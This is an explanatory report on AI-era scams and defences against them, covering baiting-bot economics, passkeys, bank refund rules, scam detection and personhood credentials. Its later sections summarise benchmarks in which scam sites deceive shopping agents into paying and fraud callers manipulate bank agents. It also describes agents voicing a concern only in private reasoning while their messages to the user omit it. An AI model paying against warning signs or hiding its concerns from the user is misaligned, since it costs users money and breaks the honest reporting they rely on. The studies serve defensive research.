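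The scammer gains 100 points when a victim pays, loses 5 for each turn with a baiter and loses 20 for giving up. The baiter gains 3 points a turn and 150 for an account. Satyam and colleagues calculated good strategies for both sides and simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting.

When baiters made up 30% of conversations, they obtained an account in 23% of those conversations, and 53% of real victims paid. The scammer's average result became negative when the baiters' share reached between 55% and 60%. Baiters collected the most accounts at a share of about 45%, because above that level scammers gave up too quickly. Deterring scammers therefore requires a higher share of baiters than is best for collecting evidence.

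### Would the threshold hold against agents?

The 55–60% threshold depends on the cost of labour. Losing a mule account does not lower the scammer's score in a conversation, so he runs at a loss only because of wasted turns and the penalty for giving up, and an AI agent loses less from both.

Satyam and colleagues simulated a scammer whose turns cost an eighth as much. With 30% baiters, the scammer's average payoff rose from 29 to 40 points, but the researchers did not recalculate the threshold. A rough estimate from their averages puts it near 90%, assuming everyone's behaviour stays the same as with 30% baiters. The same method gives 62% for the original costs, close to the published result.

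The model includes the loss of accounts only over a whole campaign. The scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and can't buy more, so he always runs out, usually in less than a simulated day. In reality he could buy more at the prices Group-IB reports. A typical simulated campaign lasts 681 conversations, and about 255 victims pay. If each pays $2,000, the scammer takes in about $510,000, and 50 new accounts at $700 each cost 7% of that. If each pays a $70 delivery fee, he takes in less than $18,000, and the new accounts would cost between $15,000 and $35,000. Extracting accounts should therefore protect people from small scams more than from large ones, unless mule accounts are so scarce that scammers can't replace them at normal prices.

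The model also assumes that a scammer loses an account as soon as a baiter learns of it. Recorded Future's *The Money Mule Solution* gives figures from Cybera, a company that uses AI personas to collect mule account details. Of the accounts that Cybera found more than once in late 2025, 28% were still active at least 30 days after it first identified them. Accounts that stay open are more likely to be found twice, so the share among all accounts may be lower. But baiters can't hurt scammers until banks act on their reports. Siadati, who worked on both the email study and the model, works at Cybera, which sells mule account data.

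Reaching 55% may be easier than it sounds, because the threshold is a share of a scammer's conversations, not of everyone he contacts. If he writes to a million real people and 1% answer, 14,000 baiters who always answer would make up 58% of his conversations. Current systems are probably far below the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence: A Smart Weapon to Scam the Scammers* reports that Vodafone diverted 435,000 scam calls to Apate's bots but blocked 37 million. The baiters would also need thousands of believable accounts, which would be subject to platforms' rules against fake profiles.

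### Does the race favour defenders?

Satyam and colleagues conclude that when both sides improve at the same pace, defenders come out ahead. They rate the scammer's ability to detect baiters and the baiters' ability to imitate victims from 0 to 1:

| Detection | Imitation | Baiters who obtain an account | Scammer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% | 14.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% | 13.4 |
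| 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% | 16.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% | 18.4 |

The paper calls this path "equal pace", but after the first row the baiters are always ahead. When the scammer leads, with detection at 1 and imitation at 0.5, only 8.7% of baiters obtain an account. The two scales also don't share a unit, so a step of 0.25 may be easy for one side and very hard for the other.

The scammer's overall payoff rises even on the path that favours baiters. The baiters collect more accounts, but the scammer is no worse off in any one conversation, so the benefit of baiting again depends on whether banks close those accounts and how much new ones cost.

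Scammers could also test people in ways the model leaves out. The personas Spokoyny and colleagues built could not make a voice or video call. A scammer could insist on a call, or ask for a small payment to an account he is willing to lose, before revealing the one he needs.

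## Defences that do not depend on who is attacking

A bank that holds a suspicious payment overnight doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI agent persuaded the customer to make it. Measures like this act on something every attacker needs, such as a login, a payment or a way to reach the victim. Each one stops some attacks and leaves others open:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open |
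|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Stealing a login through a lookalike website | Account recovery, help desks, payments the victim makes |
| Call-back to a known number | A stranger posing as a bank, relative or executive | A phone line the attacker controls, or a contact the victim has only met online |
| Code word | A clone of a familiar voice | Anyone with whom the victim has not agreed a word |
| Two-person approval | A payment by one deceived employee | Two deceived employees, and people who bank alone |
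| Payee-name check | A payment to a mule whose name doesn't fit the story | A story that explains the name, or an account in the victim's own name |
| Payment delay | Scams that rely on urgency | Scams the victim still believes after the delay |

### Why a lookalike site cannot steal a passkey

A passkey replaces a password with a secret that the user never sees or types. If Joan's bank offered passkeys, she would use one like this:

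1. When she sets it up, her phone creates a pair of linked keys. The bank gets the public key, while the private key stays on her phone or in her password manager, stored with the bank's web domain.
2. Each time she logs in, the bank sends a new random number.
3. Her browser checks which domain it is connected to, and her phone looks for a passkey stored for that domain. If it finds one, it asks for her fingerprint or PIN.
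4. The phone uses the private key to sign the random number together with a record of the domain. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

On a lookalike site, the passkey login fails at the third step because the phone has no passkey for that domain, even if it differs from the bank's by only one letter. The scammer could pass on a random number from the real bank, but a signature made on the lookalike site would record the wrong domain, and the bank would reject it. An old signature would also fail because the number changes with every login.

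Joan also can't read her private key to a caller, the way she could read out a password or a six-digit code. Software compares the domains, so a more convincing message doesn't improve the scammer's chances.

The scammer can still look for another way in. If the bank also accepts passwords, the scammer can use the lookalike page to claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for a password instead. Account recovery is a bigger weakness, because people lose their phones and every company needs some way to let them back in. In 2023, attackers broke into the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. MGM put the cost at about $100 million.

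A company can make account recovery safer by requiring an in-person visit, or by waiting a few days and alerting the customer's other devices. Both inconvenience customers who really have lost a phone.

A passkey also doesn't protect a victim who logs in to the real site. The Russian espionage group's emails exploited genuine sign-in pages, where a passkey would probably have worked normally. Joan logged in to her real bank before sending her savings to a money mule.

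### Call-backs, code words and second approvals

A call-back would have protected Joan. She would have hung up and dialled the number on the back of her bank card, not one from the text message or a web search. A caller can fake the number on her screen, but that doesn't redirect her call to the bank. A call-back fails if the attacker has taken over the phone line, and it can't help with an online friend who supplied the only number she has for them.

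A family can agree on a code word to guard against cloned voices. They should choose it in person, since a scammer who obtained years of their messages could find a word they had typed. If someone who sounds like Joan's son calls and asks for bail money, she asks for the word. If the caller says he is too upset to remember it, she should hang up and call her son.

Companies can require two people to approve large payments. Suppose a scammer can fool one employee in ten. The scammer would fool both approvers at one company in 100 if the second checks the request independently, but at close to one in ten if the second assumes that the first has checked. Both approvers need their own way to confirm the request, such as calling the executive on a known number. Joining the same video call isn't enough, because the same fake executive could deceive both. In the alleged $129 million fraud, an operations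 department stopped a $2.85 million payment after another employee had authorised it.

### Checking the name and slowing the payment

British banks use a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If Joan's caller said that the "safe account" was in her own name, the check would warn her that the names didn't match. The caller could avoid the warning by giving her the student's real name and describing him as a fraud officer. He could also have her open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange in her own name, which would pass the check, and then talk her through sending the coins to him.

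Delaying a payment gives the victim time to calm down or speak to a relative. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. This suits bank impersonation, where the victim may realise by the next morning that the story is false. A romance-baiting victim may still want to pay after three days, but such victims often pay many times, so the bank has several chances to intervene. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade association, reports an average of 9.7 payments per victim in romance scams.

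Holding payments also inconveniences honest customers. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, which the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) wrote for Britain's payments regulator, found that scams took £116 of every £1 million sent through the country's main instant payment system. At that rate, if a bank held 1% of the money its customers sent and caught half of the scam money, only £58 of every £10,000 it held would be going to scammers. Banks can delay fewer honest payments by holding only large payments to new recipients, but they would then miss many small scams.

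### The three banks behind most spam

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, is the classic argument for attacking criminals' payments instead of their messages. At the time, spam mostly advertised medicines, counterfeit watches and pirated software. The researchers traced these businesses from the link in the email through the domain and web server to payment and delivery. They also placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks processed the payments.

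In one study of spam, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods. The sellers used thousands of domains and could replace one cheaply within hours, but finding a new bank willing to process their card payments took much more time and money. A later study by McCoy and colleagues found that when brand owners complained to the card networks, the networks got merchant accounts closed, which badly disrupted some sellers.

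Payments to scammers are harder to block. The spam sellers needed card payments because their willing customers expected to pay by card. A scammer can tell the victim how to pay, and can collect the money through mule accounts at many banks or in cryptocurrency.

But mule accounts are still unevenly spread. Before Britain changed its rules, the worst banks and payment firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to all the payments they handled, as the best. Pressure on the worst firms could therefore achieve a lot.

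### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who were tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half. The receiving bank therefore loses money when it lets a mule open an account, which gives it a new reason to find mules.

The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports that banks can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent and can deduct up to £100 from each claim. According to the payments regulator, the PSR (2026), victims got back 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months of the reimbursement rule. Frontier Economics found that victims got back 65% of all losses in the first year, up from 54% before the rule. Its figure is lower than the PSR's because it includes payments that the rule doesn't cover.

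Frontier Economics also estimates that scam losses were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier had no control group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received scam money at the highest rates cut those rates by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. Some of that pattern would appear anyway, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look more normal in the next. But the reductions were large, and firms said in interviews that the rule had led them to do more.

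UK Finance disputes the fall, because its own figures show losses from these scams rising by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics dates each scam by when the victim paid and includes only scams reported within six months, whereas UK Finance dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes many payments from before the rule, while Frontier Economics' estimate misses many made after it. The estimate therefore provides good evidence about scams that victims notice quickly, but little about romance-baiting.

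The latest figures suggest that any fall may not have lasted. According to UK Finance data in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses from authorised payment scams in the first half of 2026 rose by 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, and cases rose by 25% to 138,345. Investment scams made up £126.3 million of the losses, so slow reporting could again explain part of the rise in losses. Slow reporting is less likely to explain the increase in cases, because about 69% of cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice when the goods don't arrive.

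### Three objections to making banks pay

The most common worry is that people who expect a refund will become careless. Banks refused only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. In a survey of over 1,500 adults, reimbursed victims said they felt more vigilant, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, but people may misjudge their own caution. Only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to expect a refund. Carelessness could grow as more people learn about the rule.

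Another objection is the cost, some of which banks may pass on to honest customers. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs banks an extra £44–56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting that cost from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a benefit of £17–29 million. Total refunds stayed about the same because banks refunded a larger share of losses as losses fell.

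The strongest objection to the rule is that scammers may have moved to payments it doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net fall in losses was only £34 million, less than the extra cost to banks. The rule's benefit could be larger, because scams might have grown without it and the calculation leaves out the distress that victims avoided.

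Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period. They were already growing before the rule began, and Frontier Economics' overall estimate includes many of them, so also subtracting the increase would count it twice. But the rule still leaves a gap for romance-baiting, because victims often pay through an exchange account in their own name.

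The £100 deduction also leaves a gap for small scams. A buyer who lost a $70 delivery fee in the free-furniture scam might get nothing back, and the bank would then lose nothing by letting the payment through. Cheap AI conversations make these small scams profitable. The number of scam payments in Britain rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams, though the data do not show that AI was the reason.

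### What Australia and Singapore do differently

British banks pay for scam refunds, even though 58% of scam cases start on online platforms. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, spreads responsibility more widely. It requires designated banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

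The framework takes effect sector by sector. Australia's reported losses fell 25.9% in 2024, before the law existed, so the fall is not evidence that the framework works.

Singapore relies more on stopping the payment. Customers of its main banks can lock part of their savings so that nobody, including the customer, can move it online. Since July 2025, police have been able to restrict a person's bank account for 30 days at a time if they believe the person is about to pay a scammer, even if the person objects. In October 2025, major banks began to hold or reject online payments that would quickly drain more than half of an account containing at least S$50,000.

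These measures would probably have saved Joan's money. The police power goes furthest, because it lets the state stop a competent adult from spending her own savings. Singapore's refund scheme, by contrast, wouldn't have helped her, since it covers phishing in which the criminal makes the payment, not payments that victims authorise.

Singapore's police reported scam losses of S$456 million in the first half of 2025, about 13% less than a year earlier. The savings lock and the refund scheme may have contributed to the drop, but the police power and the new holds came too late to affect it.

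### An assistant that listens for scams

Software can also warn the victim during the conversation. Google's Scam Detection, available on some of its phones, analyses a call on the phone itself and sounds an alert if it recognises a pattern typical of scams. Software like this can listen for requests that a real bank wouldn't make, such as moving savings to a "safe account", without having to work out whether the caller is human.

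The best measurements come from EARS, software by Ma and colleagues that identifies scam scenarios from a bank's conversations with its customers. When the customer first mentions something revealing, EARS identifies the right scenario 56–58% of the time. Accuracy rises by 11–16 percentage points after one more exchange and reaches 78–79% after six. A warning after a single suspicious sentence would therefore often describe the wrong scam, and waiting for one more answer takes only seconds.

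These results may not carry over to real customers. A security company generated the test conversations from real fraud investigations because privacy rules prevented it from sharing the originals, although the paper's abstract calls the conversations real. The simulated customers also described what had happened, whereas scammers often coach victims to lie to the bank. An assistant on Joan's phone would have access to the caller's own words, but only if she let it listen to her calls.

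### When a scam deceives the assistant

People increasingly let AI agents shop and pay for them, which gives scammers a new kind of victim. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on working copies of 363 reported scam websites, and also included 53 legitimate websites. The scam sites were in 26 languages and included fake shops, investment platforms and rental listings. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary request, such as booking a rental, and counted it as deceived if it paid or handed over the information the site was designed to collect.

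In a separate test, they asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam:

| Model | Deceived while doing the task | Finished the task on legitimate sites | Recognised scam sites when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
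| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

The agents protected secrets much better than money. They went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Passkeys have a similar limit, since they protect Joan's login but can't stop her from sending her savings to a scammer.

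In 45% of the cases where a site deceived an agent, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One site asked for a $150 rental deposit to a private owner and said it would not count towards the rent. The agent questioned the deposit but paid it anyway. Agents often reasoned that the user's request authorised the payment. In most of these cases, the concern appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so a user reading its messages would not have seen it.

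When the researchers briefly warned three of the models that some websites may be scams and told them to check before paying, the share deceived fell by 24 percentage points. Their task completion rate on legitimate sites also fell, by 3 points. Telling the models that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

A separate check before each payment might work even better. When asked directly, the models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them. If a check did as well in practice, it would reduce the average deception rate from about 22% to about 1% and wrongly flag roughly 4% of legitimate sites. Wu and colleagues did not test adding such a check.

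Real scam sites may be harder to spot than the test sites. To make the test fair, the researchers made sure a warning sign appeared before the agent could pay, which meant adding one to about half of the sites. But Haiku and the Flash models are cheaper models, and stronger ones may do better. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether an agent is safer than a person shopping alone.

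Scammers could also practise on the assistants. A scammer can rent the model that shops for Joan and adjust his site until the model pays, which he couldn't do with Joan herself. The same site might then work on many other people's copies of that model.

### When the bank's own agent answers

Banks are starting to use AI agents for customer service, which moves the help-desk problem to software. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) had four models act as agents at an invented bank, with tools to reset PINs, change contact details and move money. Another model played the caller in 107 fraud scenarios. In 17 of them, the caller spread the attack over several steps, for example by failing an identity check and then making a request that would have been acceptable from someone who had passed.

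| Model | Handled safely, all scenarios | Account takeover | Authorised payment scam | Money mule | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 9 of 17 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 57.9% | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 17 |

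The researchers had given these agents the bank policies relevant to each scenario. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right policy among 698 documents, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

The poor results on money mules matter most for scams, since an agent that misses a mule helps keep open the account the scammer needs. But a failure doesn't always mean that money would have been lost, because an agent could also fail by not recognising the warning sign or by giving the wrong reason when it passed the case to a person.

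Pai and Xian call the results preliminary. They ran each scenario once, and a small model judged the transcripts without checking which actions the agent had taken. They also tested no honest customers, so the scores don't show how many people a stricter agent would wrongly turn away.

A bank can limit the damage without a better model by setting its payment system to refuse certain actions whatever the agent decides, so that a caller who persuades the agent still can't get the money. For example, the system could refuse to send money to a new recipient within a day of a PIN reset.

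### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could also require each account holder to prove they are a real person. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a digital credential for this. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can use cryptography to show a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name, and two websites can't tell that they are dealing with the same person.

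The main benefit is a limit on how many accounts one operator can create. If a dating app allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted 4,700 fake personas would need 4,700 people's credentials. The app could also permanently ban a scammer's credential, so they couldn't return with just a new email address.

A credential doesn't show that its holder is honest or is the one typing. A scam compound could take credentials from the many people inside it, and others would sell theirs, just as some already rent their bank accounts to criminals. The owner of a credential could also let an AI agent write all the messages. A "verified human" label might then make the scammer more convincing, because Joan could take it as proof that her new friend is genuine.

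The check also requires honest users to give up some privacy. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, identifies people by scanning their irises, and authorities in Spain and Hong Kong have ordered it to stop collecting the scans. Cryptography can hide a person's identity from websites, but whoever issues the credential still has to check who they are, and a government could refuse credentials to its critics.

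Others could lose access altogether. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and some older or disabled people would struggle with an app or a scanner. A platform could make the credential optional and limit only how many strangers an unverified account can contact. This would slow an agent with thousands of accounts but still let people without the credential write to friends.
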